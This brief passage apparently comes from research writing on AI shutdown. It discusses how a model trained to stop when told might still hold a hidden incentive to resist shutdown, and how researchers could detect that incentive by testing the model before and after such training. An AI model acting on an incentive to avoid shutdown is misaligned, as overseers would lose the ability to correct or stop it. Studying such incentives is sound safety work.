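A model might obey in every condition because its developers trained it to stop when told, whatever it believes. That would be good for safety, but it would not show that the incentive was absent. Researchers could look for the incentive by running the same test on the model before and after that training.
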